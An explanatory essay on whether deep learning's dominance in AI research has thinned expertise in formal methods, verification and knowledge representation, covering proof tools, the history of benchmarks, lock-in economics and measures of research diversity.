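# Deep learning's dominance in AI research and the loss of formal methods, verification and knowledge representation expertise

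## Deep learning, formal methods and the claim that expertise has been lost

Deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI models, is the training of neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training changes these values little by little until the function's outputs fit the examples. A network can learn to recognise dogs this way from many pictures of them, without anyone writing down rules. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) dates the start of the method's dominance to December 2012, when the network AlexNet achieved a breakthrough error rate on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures.

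As deep learning has succeeded, some people have come to worry that computer science is losing people who can state exactly what a system should do, prove that the system does it, and write knowledge down in a form a machine can reason with. Some proposals for making AI safe rely on these skills, so if the worry is justified, AI research is losing expertise just as it begins to need it.

### The older way of doing AI

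Symbolic AI is AI built from explicit symbols and rules of inference that people write or can read. In *Is Mathematics Obsolete?*, Avigad (2025) contrasts it with deep learning by quoting three pioneers of neural networks, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton. They describe one tradition, inspired by logic, that applies hand-designed rules to hand-designed expressions, and another, inspired by the brain, that learns its own representations from data by changing the strength of connections in a neural network. The logical tradition was dominant in the second half of the twentieth century. Its best-known products were the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, programs that drew conclusions such as medical diagnoses from rules that engineers had obtained from specialists in long interviews.

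Knowledge representation is the branch of AI that continues this work. *Current and Future Challenges in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (Delgrande, Glimm et al., 2023), a manifesto by researchers in the field, describes its basic design. A knowledge base holds statements about a domain, and a separate set of procedures draws conclusions from them. Because the two are separate, an engineer can correct a false fact without changing the reasoning procedures, and the system can explain its conclusions. In one of the manifesto's examples, the knowledge base can show that a patient did not get an effective drug because the patient is allergic to that class of drugs.

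The design also has drawbacks. Drawing conclusions from a large body of statements can take an impractical amount of computation, and some everyday knowledge is hard to express in this form. Delgrande and colleagues say that researchers arguably still do not know how to fully represent and reason with seemingly simple sentences such as "birds normally fly" and "penguins normally do not".

### Formal methods and their tools

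Formal methods are mathematical techniques for stating what a system must do and proving that it does so. The statement is called the specification, and verification means proving that the system meets it in every case it covers. Formal methods share their logic with knowledge representation, but they mostly use it to specify things being built, such as programs, chips or communication protocols, whereas a knowledge base describes subjects such as hospitals or birds.

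Formal methods rely mainly on three families of tools. One is the proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, in which a person writes a proof and the program checks every step. Proof assistants can handle almost any mathematics, but traditionally a person has had to find the proof.

A model checker requires less work from the engineer, who describes the system as a set of states and the permitted moves between them. The program then explores the states the system can reach, looking for a forbidden one. For example, a stopwatch can be stopped, running or paused, and a model checker can test whether the recorded time can ever keep changing while the watch is stopped. TLC, a widely used model checker, checks designs written in the language TLA+.

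Automated solvers decide certain logical questions without human guidance. A SAT solver takes a formula whose variables can each be true or false, and either finds values that make the formula true or shows that none exist. An SMT solver such as Z3 does the same for formulas that also include things like numbers and arrays. To prove that a program never does something bad, engineers use a solver to search for a case in which it does. If the solver shows that no such case exists, the proof is complete. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lists the solvers cvc5 and MiniSat among the kinds of program behind its tools for analysing customers' access permissions and networks.

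In practice the families overlap. Frama-C, a French toolkit for C programs, turns a program and its specification into logical formulas and passes them to solvers. If the solvers can't prove a formula, a person can try to prove it in a proof assistant.

### One function, tested and proved

A function that returns the absolute value of a whole number shows what a proof adds to testing. If the input is below zero, the function returns its negation; otherwise, it returns the input unchanged. Under the specification, the result must never be negative. Most programmers would approve this code at a glance.

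It is wrong for exactly one input. A 32-bit integer can take 2³² values, about 4.3 billion, from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. Zero takes up one of the non-negative places, so the most negative number has no positive counterpart. In Java, negating that number gives back the same number. The C standard does not define what happens.

Now suppose a tester runs the function on a million inputs drawn at random. Each draw hits the bad input with probability 1/2³², so the chance that at least one of them does is

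1 − (1 − 1/2³²)^1,000,000 ≈ 1,000,000 / 4,294,967,296 ≈ 0.00023,

or about 0.02 per cent. Even odds of finding the fault would take roughly three billion draws. In fairness to testing, an experienced tester would try the extreme values first, and a modern computer can simply run through all 4.3 billion cases. But that second escape closes quickly. A function of two such integers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and at a billion tests a second they would take more than 580 years.

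*Introduction to C program proof with Frama-C and its WP plugin* (Blanchard, 2020) applies a proof tool to the same function. The tool first proves that the result is never negative, but only because it does not check by default for overflow, where a calculation produces a number too large for the space that stores it. With that check switched on, the tool must also show that the negated value fits into 32 bits, and the proof fails.

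Blanchard's tool does not explain the failure. The solver times out, and the user has to work out why. Other verifiers give more information. In the CppVerify manual page *Your first verified function*, the tool rejects the function and reports the most negative integer as the counterexample.

Adding a precondition, a requirement on the input, that excludes the one bad value fixes the problem. The proof then succeeds, but programmers must now show that all other code using the function never supplies that value.

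Java's standard absolute-value function also has this fault, which OpenJDK's *add Math.absExact* calls "surprising, but true". That proposal added a stricter version that stops with an error instead. Error Prone's *MathAbsoluteNegative*, the documentation of a bug checker for Java, warns that programmers who use the standard function to make random numbers positive will very occasionally get a negative one.

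A program can be proved to meet its specification and still be wrong, because the specification may leave out a requirement. For example, a function that returns zero for every input satisfies the requirement that its result never be negative. *Specification and Proof of Programs with Frama-C* (Kosmatov, Prevosto and Signoles, 2013) gives students a similarly incomplete specification for a function meant to return the larger of two numbers. It requires only that the result be at least as large as both inputs, so the tool proves a version that ignores its inputs and always returns the largest representable integer. The specification also needed to require that the result be one of the two inputs.

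The trusted base of a proof is everything that must be correct for the proof to mean what it seems to mean: the checker, the assumptions and the specification. Much of a specialist's skill is knowing what belongs in it. "Formal methods expertise" therefore includes both finding proofs and knowing what to prove. These are different abilities, and finding proofs could become easy while knowing what to prove remained a rare skill.

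### Where the specialists sit

Knowledge representation is a branch of AI. Its researchers date it to a 1969 paper by the AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, and compete for jobs, students and conference places with people who train neural networks.

Most work on formal methods takes place outside AI, in programming languages, software engineering and hardware design. *It Takes a Village* (2025), which is about specifying network protocols, mentions that universities teach formal methods in dedicated courses and in parts of courses on software engineering, algorithms and programming languages. The field also has different customers from AI. Chip designers routinely use verification tools, and Kosmatov and colleagues recount that Airbus used a forerunner of Frama-C during the certification of the A380 airliner.

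The two communities overlap. Automated reasoning, the search for proofs by machine, was among the first things AI researchers attempted, and the solvers that came out of that work now serve both communities. Avigad recalls that at Carnegie Mellon University in 1996, logic was prominent in mathematics, computer science, philosophy, psychology and linguistics. Still, the institutional difference matters. If an AI department replaces its logicians with deep learning researchers, knowledge representation loses expertise directly. A verification group in a programming languages department may lose nothing, or may lose only the students who would have joined it but chose machine learning instead.

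### The claim in four premises

The claim that expertise has been lost, and that AI safety will suffer for it, bundles together four statements:

1. AI research has become a monoculture, a field in which one approach takes most of the people, money and prestige at the expense of alternatives.
2. This has thinned the training pipelines, the paths from courses through doctorates to jobs by which the neighbouring specialisms replace and add people.
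3. Alignment tooling, meaning the methods and software used to make AI systems behave as intended and to check that they do, needs the missing skills.
4. The skills are slow to regain.

People who accept one of these claims tend to accept all of them, but they shouldn't. The shortage of verification specialists would be just as real if universities had stopped training them for a reason unrelated to the monoculture, such as cost. The monoculture claim adds an explanation for the shortage, which suggests a remedy.

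"Monoculture" is a farming term for growing a single crop, which can be very productive and can crowd out everything else. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, apply the term to AI and argue that deep learning grew at the expense of other lines of research, largely because it could exploit big datasets and fast hardware. Testing this claim requires data on the shares of papers, grants and prizes that go to each approach, and on the field's thematic diversity, which is how evenly research is spread over topics and how different those topics are. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) analysed a large database of preprints and found that diversity had stagnated in recent years rather than collapsed.

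A specialism's share of a field can also fall while its number of specialists rises. If its share drops from 20 per cent to 5 per cent while the field grows tenfold, it loses its standing but has two and a half times as many people as before. So the supply of specialists could have risen even if AI were a monoculture in the full sense.

Showing that fewer people are entering these fields would require counts of courses, doctorates and job openings over decades, starting from the right date. In *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?*, Darwiche (2017) gives a vivid account of lost expertise. He describes a research community "bullied" by success into pursuing whatever currently works, and says that symbolic logic almost disappeared from AI curricula, even at departments famous for it. But this followed AI's turn to probability in the late 1980s, more than twenty years before AlexNet.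 Comparing 1985 with today would therefore mistake that loss for an effect of deep learning, and a count starting in 2012 would miss it.

Knowledge representation and formal methods may also have fared differently. In their manifesto, Delgrande and colleagues report fewer open academic posts in knowledge representation and fewer students, and they blame the success of machine learning. They also write that the field "continues to grow and thrive", and they give no figures for either statement. For formal methods, *It Takes a Village* describes many computer science programmes adding the subject.

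Student numbers cannot show whether alignment needs people with this expertise. The case that it does is often tentative. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours suggests that proof assistants might eventually help to generate programs that solve some parts of the alignment problem, provided that people can specify those parts correctly, but it describes its view as the result of a shallow investigation. Testing the premise means examining actual safety tools and identifying the skills each one requires. Much depends on which properties people can specify. They can express "this program never writes outside its own folder" in logic, but they cannot, or cannot yet, do the same for "this answer is honest". If the useful safety tools turn out to rest on experiments and monitoring, even a severe shortage of new specialists would have little effect on alignment.

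AI developers could also face a shortage of verification specialists even if expertise has not thinned, though this possibility gets less attention. Universities could be training more specialists every year while demand grows faster than supply.

The remaining question is how long recovery takes. *Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase (Experience report)* (2026) cites surveys of experts in which the top barriers to industrial use include engineers' lack of training, a steep learning curve and academic tools that nobody maintains professionally. Teaching won't fix the last of these. 80,000 Hours, however, thinks that someone with a background in computer science can learn formal verification independently. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) points to established curricula, and *Z3Guide* (2025) describes growing interest in online teaching since the pandemic.

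Courses may not teach everything, since some of the skill is tacit and learned by practice beside experts. *Formal Verification Has Become Essential*, from Galois, a company that works in verification, compares the trade to a guild. It also says that "AI makes proof abundant". If so, the years it takes to learn to write proofs will matter less than the years it takes to learn what is worth proving. It would help to know how long newcomers need to become competent at each task, and how earlier revivals turned out. A revival is under way in mathematics, where Avigad describes growing interest in formal proof and several large collaborative projects in Lean.

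## What a research monoculture is and how deep learning became one

The most important part of the definition of a research monoculture is "at the expense of alternatives". A field can put nine-tenths of its effort into one approach and stay healthy if enough people keep developing the others and teaching them to students. It becomes a monoculture when one approach is so popular that the others run out of money, jobs and readers.

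### Other things called monoculture

"Monoculture" has several other meanings in writing about AI. In 2021 the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analysed algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. If ten employers use the same program to screen job applications, a single mistake rules an applicant out of all ten jobs, where separate methods would have left nine other chances.

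In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) study generative monoculture, which earlier work defined as model output that is much less varied than the data available for training. They asked eight families of open models for solutions to climate change, using 64 wordings of the question and 50 repetitions of each, and compared each model before and after post-training, the later stage in which developers shape a model's behaviour. Other writers worry about monoculture in science as a whole. The Living Library's *AI is turning research into a scientific monoculture* describes psychologists and behavioural scientists who all look for an "AI angle" and end up framing and testing their questions in similar ways.

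All of this can happen without a monoculture in AI research. Employers could all buy the same excellent hiring program even if researchers worked on a very wide range of methods. A field devoted entirely to deep learning could also produce a hundred models that disagree with one another.

A monoculture is harder to distinguish from what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called a paradigm. Kuhn argued that researchers in a mature science share an achievement that they accept as a model for further work. Most of them then do "normal science", extending that achievement in detail and setting aside results that don't fit until too many accumulate. Kuhn thought this narrowness was largely useful, because people who don't have to argue about foundations can study problems in depth.

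A paradigm is something researchers share, whereas a monoculture is a pattern in how they distribute their effort. Deep learning has plenty of "normal science", Kuhn's term, which Koch and Peterson apply to the small, steady gains that researchers report on standard tests. It has much less agreed theory. The AI researcher François Chollet told them that the field builds systems and is doing engineering, not science.

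### A science with one successful theory

Chemistry is a hard case for the definition of a monoculture because a single theory has nearly all the researchers and funding. Nearly every chemist accepts that matter consists of atoms, and no chemistry department keeps a specialist in phlogiston, the substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning materials gave off.

A research monoculture differs from ordinary agreement on a theory in two ways. Chemists share a theory, but they pursue many questions with many methods, so jobs and grants are spread widely. They also dropped the phlogiston theory because experiments contradicted it, and they lost no useful tool by doing so. The theory held that metals give something off when they burn, but burning metals gain weight.

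Deep learning overtook machine learning methods such as decision trees and support vector machines, but nobody refuted them. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of questions that a person can read, and a support vector machine finds the boundary that best separates two groups of examples. Koch and Peterson point out that millions of data scientists and academics still use these methods where training a deep network is impractical or accuracy is not the only concern. So a reasonable test is whether the neglected alternative can still do something that the dominant approach does badly.

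Researchers can fail this test without noticing. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) recall in *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* that support vector machines looked stronger than neural networks on the benchmarks of the late 1990s and early 2000s, so researchers switched to them. In 2003, many sensible people would have considered neural networks a discredited idea.

The philosopher Kevin Zollman showed in 2007 how a community can make this kind of mistake without anyone being foolish. In his model, each scientist chooses between two methods based on the results they can see. If everyone sees all the results, a run of unlucky ones can lead the whole community to drop the better method, and then nobody produces the evidence that would correct the error. If each scientist sees only a few colleagues' results, someone is likely to keep using the better method long enough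 to show that it is better. Less connected communities in the model therefore take longer to agree but are more likely to choose the right method.

### How benchmarks changed the field

Koch and Peterson wrote the most detailed history of AI's convergence. They interviewed 45 people, including former doctoral students of the symbolic AI groups, government officials who introduced standard tests, and researchers at companies such as Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Apple. They also used 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018 at 14 leading venues to estimate how often new work appeared on each of five approaches.

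Their explanation is based on how a field judges its own work. In what they call organic evaluation, researchers review, cite and build on one another's papers, and over years they weigh many qualities, including accuracy, simplicity, explanatory power and cost. In formal evaluation, everyone's work is scored on one or a few measures chosen in advance, as in drug trials. Most sciences use both, but AI, they argue, came to rely almost entirely on formal evaluation.

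In the first of their three eras, from 1955 to 1987, AI research had no scores and its organic evaluation barely worked. Its leaders disagreed about what they were trying to build. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell wanted to reproduce human thinking, John McCarthy wanted logical inference, and Marvin Minsky thought intelligence would emerge from many simple parts interacting. Their main funder, the US defence research agency DARPA, had a policy of funding people rather than projects. According to a history DARPA commissioned, its programme managers in the 1980s often lacked the expertise to judge the work, so they looked at how nervous the speakers were instead.

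For a long time, AI researchers could get funding by promising future results. That ended in the 1980s, when investors and funders withdrew after expert systems proved limited to what engineers had typed in. One medical program diagnosed a man with a disease of the female reproductive system because no one had entered how a patient's sex affects which diseases are possible.

The second era, from 1987 to 2011, began with a contest proposed in 1985 by Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget for speech recognition. Entrants would transcribe recordings they had not heard before, the program with the most correct words would win the grant, and everybody would have to share their methods. This is a benchmark, which consists of a task, a set of examples and a measure of success. In the first contest, in 1987, a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon competed against a hidden Markov model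 from the company BBN. A hidden Markov model is a statistical program that works out the most probable words behind a series of sounds, a technique linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering". The statistical program won narrowly that year and easily the next, when five more teams took part.

These contests were part of the turn to probability after which, as Darwiche recalls, logic almost disappeared from AI courses.

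*AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) traces the shared test to Bell Labs in the early 1960s, before DARPA adopted it. W. H. Highleyman and a colleague had 50 people write out the alphabet and the ten digits, and Highleyman offered the resulting 1,800 characters to other laboratories for the cost of copying and postage. One recognition method that had scored 78.4 per cent in its inventors' own trial scored 19.6 per cent on the shared characters. The best argument for benchmarks is still that they expose claims that hold only in the laboratory that made them. DARPA later attached money and official standards to the practice.

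AI had both benchmarks and a variety of methods for about 25 years, so benchmarks alone did not create a monoculture either. Koch and Peterson describe decision trees, Bayesian networks, support vector machines and other methods becoming popular in turn, each reasonably competitive on accuracy and with its own strengths. Reviewers still cared about qualities other than accuracy. Many papers included learning curves, which show how accuracy rises with the number of training examples, so reviewers could credit a method for learning from little data.

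In the third era, from 2012 to 2021, deep learning pulled far ahead of other methods. AlexNet's design closely resembled that of a network Yann LeCun had built in 1989, but AlexNet was much larger. LeCun's network had three hidden layers and about 10,000 parameters, while AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million parameters. Its makers trained it on graphics cards with ImageNet's 1.3 million labelled pictures, and its error rate was more than ten percentage points below that of any competitor.

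After that, researchers found that a bigger network with more data nearly always scored higher. Leading conferences expected a new record in accuracy, and a doctoral student who needed a publication could set one most reliably by enlarging or adjusting the current record-holder. A student with a new approach had to invent it and also match years of other people's tuning, and earned no leaderboard points for a system that used less electricity or gave answers a person could follow. Companies reasoned the same way. A scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that an intellectual breakthrough is unpredictable, whereas with more data and computation "at least you are guaranteed" some improvement.

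Some researchers objected. When Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht accepted an award at the 2017 NeurIPS conference for work from 2007, they compared deep learning to alchemy and recalled that colleagues had insisted on mathematical guarantees a decade earlier. LeCun replied that avoiding a working method because it has no theory yet is like looking for lost keys under the street light.

A later version of the paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, puts more weight on a feedback loop. Benchmarks favoured deep learning because it was the most accurate method. But deep networks are opaque, so reviewers had little to assess except the score, which made benchmarks even more important. The loop is a better explanation than benchmarks alone because it accounts for the 25 years in which benchmarks coexisted with a variety of methods.

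The statistics show that deep learning outgrew other kinds of machine learning, which is a narrower claim than the word "monoculture" suggests. Publication on the rival methods stayed roughly level after 2013. Koch and Peterson count this as decline because the field as a whole was growing exponentially. That is fair as a statement about prominence, but it does not show that there were fewer specialists. The rivals they tracked were also all within machine learning, and none of the 14 venues specialises in knowledge representation or verification, so the data do not show what happened to researchers in those areas.

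The history also stops in 2021. Since then, companies have gained more freedom to choose how they present their results. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) examines the benchmarks that developers highlight and concludes that they work less as standard measurements than as "flexible narrative devices" for marketing. If the contests have become less strict while deep learning remains just as dominant, something else must be sustaining its dominance.

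### Why a leading approach stays ahead

Hardware is one possible explanation for deep learning's dominance. The computer scientist Sara Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea succeeds because it suits the available machines and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Engineers designed graphics chips for video games, to do the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once. The chips happened to suit neural networks, which consist mostly of such arithmetic. A logic solver, by contrast, tries a value, follows the consequences, and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. Each step depends on the one before, so the work is hard to split among thousands of small processors.

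The disadvantage may not last. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) addresses the common complaint that methods combining networks with logic cannot scale. Exact calculation can become impractical because the structures it needs may grow exponentially with the size of the logical formula. But researchers can now run some of these methods on graphics chips, and can replace exact answers with approximate ones. One such approximation lets them train on protein designs with several thousand interacting amino acids. However, an approximate answer may lose the guarantee that made logic attractive.

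Economists offer another explanation, which doesn't depend on luck with hardware. W. Brian Arthur studied technologies with increasing returns, which become more useful as more people adopt them. A made-up example shows how this can lock a field into the worse approach. Suppose approach A is worth 10 to its first user, and each earlier user adds 1, through shared software or colleagues who can help. Approach B starts at 8, but each earlier user adds 3. The first researcher picks A. The second compares 11 for A with 8 for B and also picks A, as does everyone after that. Yet the third researcher gets only 12 from A, and would have got 14 from B if the first two had chosen it. Each researcher picked the approach that was worth more to them at the time, and none of them can fix the result by switching alone.

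Something like this lock-in happened in machine translation, where it shut out neural networks but eventually ended. Lotfi and colleagues note that researchers had published neural approaches by 1997, but statistical systems, with years of engineering behind them, dominated until about 2014.

The economist Daron Acemoglu has modelled why people put too little work into a technology that is second-best today but may be needed later. Suppose the world will switch to the second technology at some unknown time, with a chance of about 5 per cent a year. Anyone who improves it now earns nothing until the switch. Meanwhile, other people may improve it further, with a chance of, say, 20 per cent a year, and then the rewards go to them. If both events arrive at random at these rates, the chance that the switch comes while the original improvement is still the latest is

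0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20) = 0.2.

The inventor therefore gets the reward in one case out of five, while society benefits in all five because the later improvements build on the first. This gap leads to too little work on the alternative, even when everyone can see that it may be needed. In Acemoglu's model, researchers with unusual interests partly make up for this because they work on the unfashionable technology anyway.

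The remedy depends on which explanation is right. New chips might undo a hardware lottery, but they would not give logicians more reason to do work whose benefits go to other people.

### The case that the field chose correctly

All these mechanisms could be at work and AI researchers could still have picked the best approach. The classic statement of this view is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), by the reinforcement learning pioneer Rich Sutton. He argues that for 70 years AI researchers have repeatedly made the mistake of building their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This is satisfying and helps at first, but then progress levels off. A simpler method that can use much more computation overtakes it, because computation keeps getting cheaper.

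Sutton's examples are strong. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. The same pattern appeared in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In vision, networks that learn from data replaced features designed by hand.

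The argument has grown stronger since 2019. Deep learning systems now write working software and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove, and Lotfi and colleagues, who criticize benchmark culture, accept that models had largely saturated the leading benchmarks by mid-2026. Given this record, it's hard to believe that AI would have become capable sooner if its researchers had divided their time evenly among five approaches. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* accepts the ethical and practical complaints against benchmarks but still calls their success in driving progress undeniable.

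But Sutton's lesson is about more than deep learning. He names two methods that keep improving with more computation, learning and search, and the chess program won by search. SAT solvers also search, so his argument is strong against expert systems, whose makers entered knowledge by hand, but much weaker against automated reasoning.

Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, argue for neuro-symbolic AI, which joins neural networks to explicit reasoning, and reject the idea that scaling is enough. In their view, networks alone reason poorly about structured problems, need too much data, and do not easily absorb expert knowledge. They add that networks are opaque, can break rules they are supposed to follow, and do badly when conditions differ from their training data.

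Part of this case is out of date, because the studies that Belle and Marcus cite on the weak reasoning of language models date from 2022 to 2025, and the models have improved enormously since. The point about rules does not depend on how capable the models are. A network assigns probabilities to possible outputs, so a forbidden output may be very unlikely without being impossible. Belle and Marcus acknowledge that their own approach does not fully solve this. A network trained with a logical rule may still violate it afterwards, and formal methods can miss harms that nobody knows how to quantify.

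Their best example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for mathematics in which a language model guides a search for proofs and the proof assistant Lean checks them. AlphaProof shows that symbolic tools are useful at the frontier of AI, but it also suggests that the monoculture is less complete than its critics say, since some of the most impressive systems are hybrids. Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, adds a robotics experiment by Timothy Duggan and colleagues, in which a hybrid clearly outperformed purely neural models on a very small task. With three blocks, the hybrid succeeded in 95 per cent of attempts, against 34 per cent for the best neural model, and used far less energy. With a fourth block, which was new to all the systems, the hybrid succeeded in 78 per cent of attempts and the neural models failed.

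Lotfi and colleagues instead ask what the field lost by relying on benchmarks, which they concede worked. They borrow the biological term exaptation, for a trait that evolved for one purpose and later serves another, as when jawbones in the ancestors of early mammals became part of the ear. Ideas can also find new uses, but only if somebody preserves them until then. The mathematical core of backpropagation, the procedure for training neural networks, appeared in 1970 in a Finnish master's thesis on numerical errors, which no benchmark at the time could have identified as important to AI. In 1974 Paul Werbos applied it to neural networks while trying to forecast politics. Most AI researchers took it up only after 1986.

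The obvious weakness of such examples is that they all succeeded in the end. Lotfi and colleagues admit that nobody can list the ideas that died. They answer that conservationists protect biodiversity even though they can't say which extinct species would have proved essential. The analogy justifies keeping some alternatives alive, but it doesn't show how many or how much to spend on them. Neural networks are also an ironic example of a neglected idea, because a benchmark ended their neglect when AlexNet won an open contest against more fashionable methods.

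Lean is a better example for people who worry about lost expertise. It came out of formal methods, where its developers did not have to compete on image recognition benchmarks. When AI companies wanted a reliable way to check machine-written proofs, Lean already existed and there were people who knew how to use it.

### Capability and assurance

Whether converging on deep learning was a mistake depends on what the field was trying to achieve. The results strongly suggest that it was the right choice for capability, or close enough. They are much weaker evidence that it was right for assurance, which means having good grounds to believe that a system will behave as intended.

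Lotfi and colleagues distinguish between measuring capability and measuring safety. Whether a photograph contains a bird, or who won a game of Go, does not depend on the judge, but people have to work out together what counts as aligned, interpretable or safe, and they still disagree. After decades of use, researchers had reason to trust that higher scores meant more capable systems, but they have no comparable experience with safety scores.

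Benchmarks also easily miss rare failures, as random testing did in the absolute-value example. A system that fails once in a million uses has a 99 per cent chance of passing a 10,000-question benchmark without a failure, and its score is even weaker evidence if real use does not resemble the questions. Such a small failure rate hardly affects a system's place on the leaderboard, but it matters a great deal to anyone who has a million users or who faces an adversary looking for the one input that fails.

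Sun (2026), in *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that symbols might become less important for capability and more important for assurance. A traffic light reduces a complicated junction to three colours because human drivers cannot track every vehicle. Self-driving cars that exchange detailed information might not need the light, but pedestrians and the city officials who write the rules still would. Similarly, Sun argues, AI systems may need less explicit logic to make decisions, while people need more of it to state what they want and check that they get it.

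This argument rests on principle, not experiment, but it explains why losing the logicians could have been a mistake even if the field was right to stop building AI out of logic. The position of Lotfi and colleagues supports the logicians less than it appears to. If the hard part of safety is that people have not agreed on what they want, then AI needs philosophers and social scientists at least as much as it needs verification specialists, because verification specialists can't prove anything without a specification.

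## Measuring how far AI research has narrowed

Koch and Peterson counted papers up to 2018 and found that deep learning had outgrown other kinds of machine learning. Their counts do not show how varied AI research is as a whole. To measure that, researchers sort papers into topics and calculate a diversity index, a single number for how varied a collection is. Ecologists use such indices for the species in a habitat, and economists use them for the industries in an economy. The choice of index matters because some change sharply when one topic becomes very large and others do not change at all.

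### What a diversity index measures

A field is diverse if it has many topics, its papers are spread evenly over them, and the topics differ a lot from one another. Researchers call these properties variety, balance and disparity. A field with fifty topics has high variety, but its balance is poor if one topic accounts for 95 per cent of the papers, and its disparity is low if all fifty are ways of recognising images.

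The Herfindahl index measures balance. It is the sum of the squared shares of the topics:

H = p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²

Here p₁ is the first topic's share of all papers, p₂ the second's, and so on. In a large collection, H is the chance that two papers drawn at random are on the same topic. It is 1 when all papers are on the same topic and 1/n when n topics have equal shares, so a higher H means less diversity.

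Disparity plays no part in this calculation. Suppose that one field divides its papers equally among image recognition, speech recognition and machine translation, and uses neural networks for all three. Another divides them equally among neural networks, theorem proving and knowledge bases. Both have a Herfindahl index of 1/3, although the second is plainly more varied. The Rao–Stirling index tells them apart by including the distance between topics:

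RS = sum of pᵢ × pⱼ × dᵢⱼ over all pairs of different topics i and j

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between the two topics. If each pair counts once in each order, RS is the average distance between two papers drawn at random. Three equal topics make six such pairs, each with a weight of 1/9. If the topics are 0.2 apart in the first field and 0.9 apart in the second, the first scores 6 × 1/9 × 0.2 ≈ 0.13 and the second 6 × 1/9 × 0.9 = 0.6.

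Measuring the diversity of AI research requires deciding how far apart its topics are. One method is to count how often two topics appear in the same paper and to treat those that rarely do as distant. Under this method, every paper that combines two topics brings them closer together and so lowers the measured diversity of AI. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined deep learning with tree search, an older technique. Papers that make this kind of connection lower measured diversity even though they give specialists in the older technique something to do.

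The economist Martin Weitzman proposed a measure that ignores each topic's share of papers. A program joins the most similar topics first, then joins the resulting groups until all the topics form a single tree. Weitzman's measure adds up the distances along the tree. A topic with one surviving paper can add as much as a topic with ten thousand, so the measure reflects which topics still exist, however rare they are.

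### Share and number

None of these indices is enough to determine whether a field has lost expertise. In an invented example, AI researchers publish 1,000 papers a year, 300 on symbolic AI and 700 on neural networks, so the Herfindahl index is 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58. Some years later they publish 10,000 a year, 600 of them on symbolic AI. The index has risen to 0.06² + 0.94² ≈ 0.89, even though the number of symbolic papers has doubled. In the table, the distance between the two topics is 1.

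| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Symbolic papers | 300 | 600 |
| Symbolic share | 30% | 6% |
| Herfindahl index | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Rao–Stirling index | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| Weitzman's measure | 1 | 1 |
| Neural papers for each symbolic paper | 2.3 | 15.7 |

This field has become a monoculture by the Herfindahl and Rao–Stirling indices. Weitzman's measure has not changed, because both topics still exist. Yet a company could probably find someone who understands logic more easily than before, since symbolic AI researchers now publish twice as many papers.

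The indices can also fail to show a decline. If the original field shrank to 500 papers, 150 of them symbolic, every index would stay the same even though half the work had disappeared.

Even the number of papers is only a rough guide to the number of specialists, less accurate than the number of doctorates, because 600 papers could come from twice as many people as before or from the same people writing twice as much.

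A speciality's share of the field still affects its future. Professors vote on whom to hire, and students choose among the courses and supervisors they encounter, so a speciality with 6 per cent of a field may struggle to replace its people even while it grows. Its share could also affect safety. If symbolic specialists have to check what neural network researchers build, each specialist in the example has nearly seven times as much to check as before. How serious that is depends on how much of the work is automated, because a team that writes specifications by hand can serve only a few projects, while one good automated solver can serve thousands.

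### AI papers up to 2020

Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos applied all these measures to real papers in *A narrowing of AI research?*. They downloaded all 1.84 million papers posted up to August 2020 on arXiv, a website for preprints (papers shared without waiting for peer review). Four of the site's categories, covering AI, machine learning and neural computing, held just under 89,000 papers. To find AI research in other subjects, they also searched the remaining categories for papers with unusually many terms typical of those four.

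They then ran a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together in abstracts, without a preset list of topics. It produced 750 topics, and the researchers threw out 193, mostly strings of academic filler such as "recent previous variety ones demonstrating". The remaining topics included one about proofs and automated reasoning and another about recommendation systems. The model treats each paper as a mixture of topics, so adding up the mixtures for a year's papers gives each topic's share of that year's research.

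Klinger and colleagues calculated three versions each of three diversity measures: balance, Rao–Stirling diversity and Weitzman's measure. The first two rose strongly after 2012 and stagnated from 2017. Weitzman's measure rose earlier and levelled off, except in one version that kept rising and then dropped in 2020, possibly because the data covered only part of that year.

The method could easily have produced this result by accident, so the researchers repeated the analysis in three ways. They redefined AI using citations, adding papers that had more than one citation link to a sample of 10,000 AI papers. They replaced the topic model with an older, more widely used one. They also drew exactly 1,000 papers from each year between 2010 and 2020, so that the large number of recent papers would not dominate the topics. For each version, they ran the model twenty times, with a random number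 of topics between 200 and 400. The results were broadly the same, with a rise in the mid-2010s followed by stagnation and, in some versions, decline.

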